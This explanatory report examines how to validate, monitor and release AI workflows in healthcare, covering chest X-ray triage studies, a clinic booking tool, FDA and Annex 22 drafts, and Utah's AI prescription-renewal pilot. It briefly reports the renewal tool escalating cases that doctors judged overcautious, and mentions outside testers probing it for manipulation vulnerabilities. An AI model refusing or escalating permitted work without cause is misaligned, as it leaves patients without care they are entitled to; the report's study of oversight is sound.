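When an output fails a check, some AI systems revise it and submit it again, which gives wrong outputs more chances to pass. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

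*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule for when an AI workflow may stop and release its work. Cho and Sun first collect wrong outputs that scored well on the automated check. They then compare each new output's score with the scores of these past failures, and use the result to raise or lower a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. To hold the chance of a false release to 10%, the workflow releases an output only if the total reaches 10.

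Cho and Sun tested their rule on programming tasks. A model had ten attempts at each task, and the check was a set of 30 tests. Another 70 tests, hidden from the system, determined whether a program was correct. On 30 tasks, the model never wrote a correct program. A rule that relied on the model's confidence released a wrong program for 77% of these tasks, while Cho and Sun's rule released none. On the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, their rule released a program for 77%, and all of those programs were correct.

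A system with no false releases in 30 tasks could still have a true false-release rate of almost 10%. The guarantee also covers only the tasks that the system can't solve, and does not limit the share of released outputs that are wrong. Cho and Sun call that share the ultimate practical target but say it is difficult to control directly.

One of their examples shows how shared errors can undermine even this rule. The task was to decide whether two lists follow the same pattern. The model never solved it, but every attempt scored 0.967, equivalent to passing 29 of the 30 tests. The total rose by about 18.5% each time and had reached 5.5 when the attempts ran out. At that rate, it would have passed 10 on the fourteenth attempt. The method assumes that, whatever happened on earlier attempts, a wrong output is no more likely to score well than the past failures were. A system that repeats the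 same mistake violates that assumption, because the repeated scores add no new evidence.

### Normal chest X-rays

Reporting chest X-rays is a good test of abstention because many films are normal and radiologists are scarce. The AI system reports only the films it confidently classes as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

In 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial system on chest radiographs from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). Three specialist radiologists set the reference standard. The system recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal radiographs as needing a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports.

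But the system classed only 130 films as normal. Of these, 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. So despite its 99.1% sensitivity, 7.7% of the reports it would have issued without review were wrong. It would also have saved little work, since the 120 films it correctly classed as normal were 7.8% of the total. Among outpatients the share was 11.6%, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023).

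A 2024 study by Plesner's group tested an AI system that clears unremarkable chest x-rays. At a threshold that missed 0.1% of the films with notable findings, the system cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* It cleared 47.1% at a 1% miss rate and 52.7% at 2%, so doubling the misses added only 5.6 percentage points. Plesner noted that the system's mistakes were on average potentially more severe than the radiologists', probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. In an RSNA press release, he estimated that the method could report more than 20% of all chest films, but called for a trial on incoming patients first.

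Such trials are still rare. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found 11 studies of autonomous classification, of which only two, in Moscow and Singapore, followed x-rays as they came in. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) have since published a third, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, in which they ran a commercial system at five NHS hospital sites for a year, recording its outputs without using them.

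| Study | Films | Classed as normal | Misses | Misses as share of all films | Misses as share of films classed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, older films | 1,529 | 130 | 10 | 0.65% | 7.7% |
| Singapore | 20,944 | 5,989 | 299 | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Moscow | 575,549 | 315,491 | 290 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

Storey and colleagues report the NHS miss rate as 0.05% of all films. But radiologists would still read the 80% that the system classed as abnormal. For a patient whose film is among the other 20%, which no radiologist would see, the relevant miss rate is 0.25%, or about one in 400.

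The rows are not directly comparable, because the NHS figure includes only clinically significant misses, while the Danish figure includes any missed abnormality. The NHS figure may also be too low, because experts reviewed only the cases where the system and the radiologist's report disagreed, and so would not have found abnormalities that both had missed. The experts had to exclude 412 of these cases because the software used to label the radiologists' reports had made a mistake.

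The Moscow study looks the most impressive. Vasilev, who led it, also led the review in which he and his colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. The review's figures for Moscow include 260,058 correctly identified abnormal films and no false alarms. Those figures would mean that 45% of the screening films were abnormal, but Vasilev and colleagues put the usual share between 1% and 20%. The study team may have counted a film as abnormal whenever the system passed it to a radiologist. If 1% to 20% of the films were abnormal, the system's 290 misses imply a sensitivity of about 95% to 99.7%, rather than the 99.9% given in the review.

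*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that British rules still require a person to sign every report, so hospitals there can't legally use these systems without review. In Europe, Oxipit has a CE mark, the approval needed to sell a medical device, for software that autonomously reports X-rays that show no abnormalities.

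Nash and colleagues also point out that radiologists don't agree on what "normal" means. An older patient with chronic lung disease may have an X-ray that is normal for that patient but would be worrying in a young adult. Even a correct report can mislead if it ignores why the X-ray was taken. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray.

Once radiologists stop reading these films, hospitals also lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to compare one reading with another. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reporting a random selection of the films the system classes as normal. At the rate of clinically significant misses in the NHS trial, a radiologist who reread 100 of these films a week would find one miss about once a month.

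## What does validating the whole workflow involve?

Rereading a random sample of the films that software has cleared is a form of monitoring, which comes late in validating a workflow. The full procedure has nine steps, and the table shows what the clinic could learn from each.

| Step | Evidence it produces | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the intended use | An agreed description of the task, the letters and the exclusions | Disagreement about what the tool is for |
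| 2. Set a limit for each harm | A list of harms with maximum rates | Harms that no planned test would measure |
| 3. Test the components | An error rate for each part | A weak part |
| 4. Test the joined system | Results on real, incomplete, corrupted and out-of-scope letters | Mismatches between parts, and bookings that should have gone to the clerk |
| 5. Make parts fail | A record of what happened after each planned fault | Requests that vanish without an alert |
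| 6. Run silently | Results on live letters, with no effect on patients | Trouble with real volumes and unfamiliar letters |
| 7. Release in stages | Appointments that patients kept or missed | Problems that arise after the booking |
| 8. Monitor | Error rates over time and by group | Sudden breakdowns and gradual decline |
| 9. Revalidate after changes | A comparison of old and new versions | Errors that an update introduced |

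Two draft documents about AI in the medicines industry address many of the same issues: the US FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) and *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. *Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the European rules on making medicines, and PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025. Neither document covers a clinic's booking tool, but the clinic could borrow from both.

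### Intended use and limits on harm

The clinic's intended use covers typed letters in English from family doctors about adults. PIC/S expects a fuller description that includes every common and rare variation in the inputs, and it expects an expert in the process to approve that description before acceptance testing starts. At the clinic, that expert would probably be the booking clerk. The clerk knows, for instance, that some letters follow up on an earlier referral, so a tool that treats them as new referrals would book the patient twice.

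Next, the clinic lists the ways the tool could harm patients and sets a limit for each. It should do this before testing, because managers who have just seen an error rate of 0.9% may decide that 1% is good enough. The table uses the sample sizes worked out earlier.

| Harm | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking of any kind | 0.4% of letters | 748 checked bookings with no errors |
| Urgent letter treated as routine | 0.2% of urgent letters | 1,497 urgent letters with no misses |
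| Medical details sent to the wrong patient | 0.1% of letters | 2,995 checked letters with no errors |
| Letter that leads to neither an appointment nor a message to the clerk | None | An evening count of every letter |

The clinic can insist on zero in the last row because the evening count covers every letter, with no need for a sample.

When the clerk checks every booking, 0.4% are wrong (first row). PIC/S would require a limit at least that strict, because it holds that a model should perform no worse than the process it replaces. That would rule out the wrong day in 1% of bookings, which the managers might otherwise have accepted. The clinic would also have to measure how well the clerk and the tool perform together now.

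### Testing the parts, then the whole

Component tests show which step most needs work. The clinic can test patient matching with pairs of patients who share a name, and text conversion with faint faxes. It should keep these test letters away from anyone who builds or adjusts the tool. PIC/S would also have the clinic record when and how often it has used the letters. A team that keeps adjusting the tool and retesting it on the same 500 letters will end up fitting it to those letters.

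Suppliers' accuracy figures need careful reading because "validation" has a second meaning. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation data" to mean the data they use to compare versions of a model during development. The glossary of Annex 22 follows this usage, but the FDA avoids it. A supplier that reports 97% accuracy on its validation set may have measured that accuracy on letters it used to choose the model.

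Good parts can still fail together, as when the model's "2" for two weeks became the calendar's "2" for routine. The clinic therefore tests the joined system on a copy of its calendar, from the paper letter to the printed appointment. It needs four kinds of letters:

- real letters, taken consecutively so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones;
- incomplete letters, such as one without its second page or the date of birth;
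- corrupted letters, such as a crooked scan or one that mixes pages about two patients;
- out-of-scope letters, such as handwritten ones, letters about children and letters meant for another clinic.

An out-of-scope letter should always go to the clerk, so booking one counts as an error even if the appointment turns out to be suitable. Suppose 5% of incoming letters are about children, and the tool books 10% of those instead of passing them on. Those five letters a month, or 0.5% of the total, are enough on their own to exceed the clinic's limit for wrong bookings.

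The real letters can give an overall error rate. The other letters show how the workflow responds to each kind of problem, but not how often such problems will occur, because the clinic chose how many of each to include.

### Making parts fail on purpose

The clinic then deliberately causes problems while still using the copy. It might disconnect the network halfway through a booking, fill the calendar for two weeks, have the model return an empty answer, or feed two sheets through the scanner at once. It should also break any part that several steps share, like the platform that took down two models in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

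For each fault, staff first write down what should happen and how quickly. If the calendar is full, for example, the letter might have to reach the clerk's queue within an hour. If it appears in neither the calendar nor the queue, staff have found a failure they might otherwise have learned about from a patient. These tests cover only the faults somebody thought of.

The people who check the tool can miss errors too. To measure how many the clerk catches, a colleague could plant 20 wrong bookings among those awaiting review, and remove any that the clerk approves so that none reaches a patient. If the clerk finds 16, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with only 20 planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

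### Silent running

Silent running means recording the tool's outputs on live inputs without using them, as Storey and colleagues did with chest X-rays. At the clinic, the clerk would book every appointment, and the managers would later compare the bookings with the tool's proposals. The clerk usually starts from the tool's proposal, so the clinic would have to hide it during this test. Otherwise the clerk might follow it, and their agreement would be little evidence that the tool was right. A specialist would then judge the letters on which the clerk and the tool disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest in case both had made the same mistake.

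A month of silent running covers about 1,000 letters, in the order and at the rate they actually arrive. It can expose a Monday backlog, an unreliable connection to the supplier, or a referral form accidentally left out of earlier tests.

The test can't show what happens once people act on the tool's output, because no patient reads its letters and its bookings never go into the calendar. The clinic therefore doesn't see how well the tool books appointments after its own earlier bookings have taken the best slots.

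### Release in stages

The clinic can limit the harm from such problems by starting small, as Utah did with prescription renewals. At first, the tool might book without approval only for patients from five family practices, and the clerk would check every booking later the same day. The tool could then handle all typed letters, and only after that would the clerk start checking just a sample of bookings.

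Before each stage begins, the managers should write down what would make them stop. One rule might be to suspend the tool as soon as it books an urgent letter as routine. Suppose a stage includes 50 urgent letters and the same-day check catches every miss. A tool that misses one urgent letter in 500, the clinic's limit, would trigger the rule about 10% of the time, and a tool that misses one in ten would trigger it more than 99% of the time. The rule would therefore stop a bad tool quickly. But 50 urgent letters without a miss are far too few to show that a tool meets the limit, so the clinic still needs the 1,497 letters from its archive.

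This is also the first time the clinic can see whether patients turn up. If Mrs Evans is still waiting for someone to confirm her "provisional" appointment, she will appear in the clinic's attendance figures as a missed appointment.

### Monitoring

After release, the clinic keeps checking. Suppose it checks 100 random bookings a month and raises an alarm if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of an alarm is

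1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ − 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ − 4,950*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸.

The table compares this rule with a more sensitive one and a less sensitive one.

| True error rate | Alarm at 2 errors | Alarm at 3 errors | Alarm at 4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| 5% | 96% | 88% | 74% |

An alarm at three errors is good at detecting a breakdown. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the clinic has an 88% chance of noticing in the first month, although the tool will make about 50 wrong bookings that month. If the clerk overlooks a fifth of the errors in the sample, the chance falls to 77%.

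The same rule is poor at detecting gradual decline. An error rate of 1% is more than twice the clinic's limit, but it would set off the alarm in only about one month in twelve. To catch gradual decline, the clinic could also add up its results once a year and investigate if it finds nine or more errors in the 1,200 bookings. The yearly check would lead to an investigation about 6% of the time at an error rate of 0.4%, and about 85% of the time at 1%.

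An overall rate can also hide the worst errors. If 5% of letters are urgent and the tool starts to miss one in five of them, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. A rise from 1% to 2% would set off the alarm in only a third of months, so urgent letters need a separate check.

Some faults are visible only when someone compares groups. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems at a drug company. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months' ratings showed that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, including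 to some problems that deserved a high one.

The clinic could make a similar comparison by counting the letters marked urgent from each family practice. If 5% of letters are urgent overall, a practice that sends 60 letters has about a 5% chance of having none marked urgent, so finding one such practice among 50 would not be surprising. If a practice sends 200 letters and none are marked urgent, somebody should read them.

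PIC/S also expects manufacturers to watch for changes in the inputs. The clinic could track the share of letters that arrive by fax or use an unfamiliar form. Software can do this for every letter, because the tracking doesn't require knowing the correct booking.

### When the tool has to stop

An alarm is little use if the clinic can't manage without the tool. The clinic needs a fallback procedure that specifies who may switch the tool off, who takes over and how staff find the bookings that may already be wrong.

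The clinic receives about 50 letters each working day. If it takes two working days to find someone who can book by hand, 100 letters will build up. If that person can handle 60 letters a day, the backlog will shrink by ten a day and take ten working days to clear. About five of those 100 letters are urgent, so the first job is to sort the backlog by urgency.

To find past errors, staff need a record of which version of the tool handled each letter. If the trouble began with an update on the 10th, they can then recheck only the bookings made since that date. Staff also need to stay in practice at booking by hand, so if the clerk has moved to other work, the clinic could have somebody do it for a day each month.

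### When a supplier changes the model

Many tools send their text to a language model that runs on another company's computers, so the model can change without the clinic doing anything. PIC/S would require a manufacturer to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. The clinic can do the same only if it knows about the change, so its contract should require the supplier to name the model version, give notice before replacing it and keep the old one available in the meantime. The clinic could also run the same 50 letters through the tool every night. A few answers may vary by chance, but a sudden shift would suggest that something has changed.

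Revalidation can build on the evidence about the old version. Suppose the clinic runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 letters, and they make the same booking for 970 of them. Any errors in those 970 are common to both versions, so a specialist has to judge only the other 30. If the new version is right on 15 of them, the old one on 12 and neither on three, the new version makes three fewer errors per 1,000 letters, a difference that could easily be chance. It also gets 12 letters wrong that the old one got right, and if several of those are urgent, the clinic may prefer to keep the old version. This comparison measures only the change in the error rate, so it can't make up for poor evidence about the old version.

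The FDA likewise ties the amount of retesting to the size of the change and its effect on performance. It recommends that manufacturers decide in advance how often to monitor a model and what would trigger a retest.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft covers AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out drug discovery, and internal office work that doesn't affect patients, drug quality or study results. A company works through seven steps:

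1. define the question that the model will help to answer;
2. define the context of use, which is the model's role and whether other evidence will also count;
3. assess the risk;
4. plan how to show that the model's output is credible;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

How much evidence is needed depends mainly on the third step, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

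The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. A model alone would now determine who could go home. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model uses images to check how full each vial of an injected drug is. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

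By the same reasoning, removing the clerk could raise the risk of the clinic's tool from medium to high without any change to the model. A weekly sample of bookings would not do the same job as the sample of vials, because the manufacturer's measurements are part of the tests before release, while the clerk's Friday sample comes after the bookings have taken effect. To copy the manufacturer, the clinic would have to hold each day's 50 bookings until the clerk had checked, say, ten. If ten of the 50 were wrong, the clerk would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one was wrong, the chance would be 20%.

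If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or narrow or abandon the use.

With this approach, a company doesn't spend months testing a model whose errors would do little harm. The approach can also apply to any kind of model, including ones that didn't exist when the FDA wrote the draft, but it depends heavily on judgement. The draft contains no numerical limits, and a company might claim that a model has little influence because an employee approves each output, even if the employee barely looks at it. The FDA partly guards against this by telling companies to evaluate the person and the model as a team.

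The FDA has recently taken a stricter line in drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April warning letter in which the agency told a drug maker that an authorised person must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The letter made no exception for well-validated tools. The article suggests that requiring less review as a tool's validated reliability increases could encourage innovation. Until the FDA explains what validation it would accept, staff who could be held responsible for violations have little reason to check less.

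The seven-step framework was still not final in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had raised doubts about the pace of its AI plans, although the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists a planned guidance document on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. For medical devices that use generative AI, an FDA discussion paper (2026) outlines a possible assessment loosely modelled on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

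### Europe's draft Annex 22

Under the draft Annex 22, manufacturers should use only static, deterministic models for critical uses, which PIC/S defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't learn while in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The draft explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses, but allows them elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for making sure that the outputs are suitable.

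By this standard, the clinic's tool could not set a letter's urgency on its own, but a simpler classifier, trained on old letters and then frozen, could if it passed the tests.

This rule is easier to apply than the FDA's ratings, and it helps when investigating errors. An investigator can reproduce a deterministic model's error by giving it the same letter again, but a language model's error may not recur, as the differences between the two GPT-5.4 screening runs suggest.

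A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still repeat the same mistake, for instance about one doctor's abbreviation. Showing that its errors are rare takes the same sample size as for a model whose answers vary, since the clinic draws its letters at random either way. And because hardly any two letters are identical, a guarantee about identical inputs is little help in predicting how the model will handle the next letter.

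When a person makes the final decision, PIC/S lets the manufacturer test the model less but requires it to monitor that person's performance as it would in any manual process. Bhandari considers the monitoring harder than the testing, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

The exclusion of language models may not last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports in *Good manufacturing practice*, its page for a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026, that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing them. EMA asked experts how far guardrails (automatic limits on what a model does) can prevent or contain hallucinations, and how guardrails can stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of the safeguards.

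Pharmaceutical Online reports that the draft received about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Applied to the clinic, the FDA's approach would let the tool book without review if the evidence were strong enough for a high-risk use. The draft Annex 22, if it applied, would rule this out whatever the evidence, because the tool contains a language model. The FDA's approach makes more sense for harms that a clinic can measure, such as bookings on the wrong day. The case for excluding language models is stronger where the acceptable error rate is too low to test, because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to make up for the missing test evidence.

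### Does validation cost more than the review it replaces?

The clinic's managers could object that all this takes more time than the clerk does. Suppose the clerk spends two minutes on each of 1,000 bookings a month, or 400 hours a year, and that the tool would still pass 15% of letters to the clerk. Going without review for the rest would save 340 hours a year. (All the timings in this example are invented.)

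Two specialists who each spent three minutes judging each of the 1,497 urgent letters would need about 150 hours in total. Checking 748 bookings for five minutes each would take another 62 hours, and the remaining tests perhaps 90. After release, monthly monitoring would take 100 hours a year, and testing two model updates might take 120. Ten clinics with the same tool could share most of this work, but each would still have to check and monitor its own bookings.

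| Hours | One clinic alone | Each of ten clinics sharing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before release | 302 | 86 |
| Review time saved per year | 340 | 340 |
| Monitoring and update tests per year | 220 | 112 |
| Net saving per year | 120 | 228 |
| Time to recover the initial work | 2½ years | 4½ months |

The objection is sound for a single clinic. Half of the initial hours are specialists' time, which costs more than a clerk's, and the supplier may withdraw the model before the clinic breaks even. A small clinic also has to do nearly as much checking as a large one. Sharing the work among clinics helps only if they receive similar letters. The packaging site in Bhandari's example had problems because it used a tool trained on data from a different kind of site.

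The managers might add that nobody asked the clerk to handle 1,497 urgent letters without a mistake. The "no worse than the process it replaces" rule partly addresses this, because it bases the tool's target on what the current process achieves. One reason to still test the tool more thoroughly is that a clerk who is puzzled by an abbreviation can ask a colleague, whereas the tool may misread it in every letter until somebody notices.

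The effort that testing takes doesn't justify skipping it. The EMA asked its experts whether controlling generative AI could take so much effort that manufacturers should not use it for certain critical tasks. The clinic could instead keep the tool but rely on it less, similar to an option the FDA gives. The tool could prepare every booking, and the clerk could check only the patient's identity and the urgency, where mistakes do the most harm. If that took one minute per letter instead of two, it would save 200 hours a year, compared with the 120 hours that a clinic on its own would save by going without review. Some of the 200 hours would go on planting errors to check that the clerk still catches them.

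## How is human review withdrawn in practice? Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for its residents, which no other American state had allowed. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video. Utah's plan is staged, like the release the clinic might use for its booking tool. Doctors first approve every renewal, then check each one afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

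A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. All three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft". The state's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce certain rules about who may authorise a renewal. Patients can still sue if the tool harms them. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

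### What happens to a request

Suppose a man's prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has run out. The tool handles his request in six steps:

1. he opens an account and proves his identity through an outside company;
2. he photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with his own;
3. the tool looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions;
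4. it asks about his condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests;
5. it compares his answers with clinical guidelines and decides whether to renew the prescription or pass the request to a doctor;
6. it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

The tool can renew only drugs on an approved list, which had about 190 entries in May 2026. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

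The tool passes a request to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

If the software can't read the label or match the name on it to the patient, it gives him an email address for technical support instead of referring him to a doctor. Like the patients in Thailand whose eye photographs the model rejected, he has to find help elsewhere. His request probably won't affect the published agreement rates, because no doctor judges it.

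### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Under the signed agreement, doctors check every decision in phase two and only a sample in phase three. The two phases are easy to confuse because in both, the patient may already have the drug when a doctor looks at the case.

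The largest change comes between phases one and two. From phase two on, only a pharmacist can stop a wrong renewal before it takes effect. A doctor who spots a mistake the next day can still phone the patient, who will have barely started a 90-day supply, but that may be too late if the drug interacts dangerously with another medicine.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the tool, but it sets no minimum for any of these measures. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, including poor results. But without set minimums, nobody outside the office can tell what results would have kept the pilot in phase one.

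### From 250 in total to 250 in each group

If 250 patients had one renewal each, doctors would review an average of 1.3 renewals for each of the roughly 190 drugs before phase two began. They would review many of the drugs only once or not at all.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The idea of separate thresholds may predate the amendment, because Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described the threshold in January as 250 prescriptions in each class.

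The new rule requires much more evidence. With nine groups, for example, phase one would cover at least 2,250 renewals. If all 250 renewals in a group were free of errors, the formula for clean samples would give an upper limit of about 1.2% on that group's error rate. But this limit is for all the drugs in the group combined. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as rivaroxaban, a stronger blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If only ten of the 250 renewals were for rivaroxaban, and all ten were free of errors, the upper limit for that drug would be about 26%.

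The unit counted has also changed, from patients in the agreement to prescriptions in the new rule. One patient may renew several drugs at once, and a patient who forgets to mention a kidney problem could cause an error in all of them. Errors may therefore cluster by patient, just as the clinic's errors cluster by family practice.

### Results after five months

The state published results after five months, all from cases that doctors had reviewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, and wanted more information, such as a blood test, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

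The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests. It assumes that when a doctor called an escalation overcautious, the doctor would have renewed the prescription.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Tool passed the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

On these figures, recommending renewal for every request would have produced 74% agreement, so the tool's 91% is less impressive than it sounds. The doctors wanted to look further into 258 requests, and the tool held back 193 of them, or 75%. The other 65 would have gone straight to a pharmacy in phase two.

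A doctor who wants a blood test before renewing a prescription hasn't necessarily found that the renewal would be dangerous. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases, and none of the reported ratings was higher than "minor-to-moderate". These results are reassuring about common mistakes, but they can't show that severe ones are rare, because the pilot was small and a doctor could stop any bad renewal before the patient received it.

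TechTarget gives the percentages without the number of cases, so it is unclear how small the sample was. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

The 91% agreement rate is also far from the error-free sample behind the 1.2% limit. With 91% agreement, about 23 of 250 recommendations would draw an objection. If each objection counted as an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 13%.

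### Counting a second opinion

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a case gets a second review when the first doctor disagrees with the tool. This can make the tool look better even though it hasn't changed. If a second doctor examined the 65 disputed renewals in the table and approved 43, the share of recommendations approved by at least one doctor would rise from 91% to 97%.

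The second opinion can only raise the figure, because the second doctor doesn't review the 655 renewals that the first one approved. If the second doctor reviewed those too and objected to 5% of them, the share approved by both doctors would be about 86%, with no change in the tool. The second opinion helps show how serious a disagreement was, but the 91% is a fairer measure of how often one doctor would have sent the renewal to the pharmacy.

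The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that doctors agreed with the tool as often as they agreed with each other. If so, part of the 9% may reflect ordinary differences of opinion, which a better model wouldn't remove. But the disagreements may not be equally serious. Two doctors might differ over whether a six-month-old blood test is recent enough, while the tool might overlook a drug interaction that both of them would catch.

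### Who judges the tool

The doctors' reviews are a weak independent check on the tool. Doctronic arranges the reviews, and its monthly reports to the state include observations by its own in-house doctors. The reviewers know what the tool recommended, which may influence them, and the company has an interest in leaving phase one. There is no evidence that the reviewers were lenient, and they objected to 9% of the recommendations, but the agreement rate alone would not reveal leniency.

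The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney disease, the tool and the doctor may both approve the renewal, and their agreement will be recorded in the pilot. The clinic's checks had the same problem with the missing page of Mrs Evans's letter.

A stronger test would give outside doctors a random sample of requests, along with each patient's full medical record, and hide the tool's recommendation. The state's slides list an independent evaluation as "initiated" but give no results. Outside testers have tried to manipulate the tool, and the office reports that they found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. This testing doesn't show how well the tool handles honest patients' requests, because a tool can resist manipulation and still misjudge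 them.

The American College of Physicians sent the Medical Licensing Board a letter urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective. By that standard, the published agreement rates are not enough to justify phase two.

### The earlier figure of 99.2%

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a much higher figure, 99.2%, which is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent care consultations by video or phone. Both of the company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. According to Becker's, Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

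Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. A patient with a sore throat describes a new problem, and the clinician decides what to do about it that day. A man who has taken lisinopril for three years may feel well, and the question is whether anything has changed that makes the drug less suitable, which may depend on a blood test result he hasn't seen.

The 99.2% agreement on treatment plans is also a loose measure. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so the treatment plans must often have matched when the diagnoses didn't. That is plausible if, for example, several viral infections call for the same advice. Still, the 99.2% shouldn't be expected to carry over to renewals. In the pilot, the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the tool's recommendations. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions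 in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that criticised the limited evidence available before the launch.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine. A doctor who renews a prescription should consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has side effects or takes new medicines, and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

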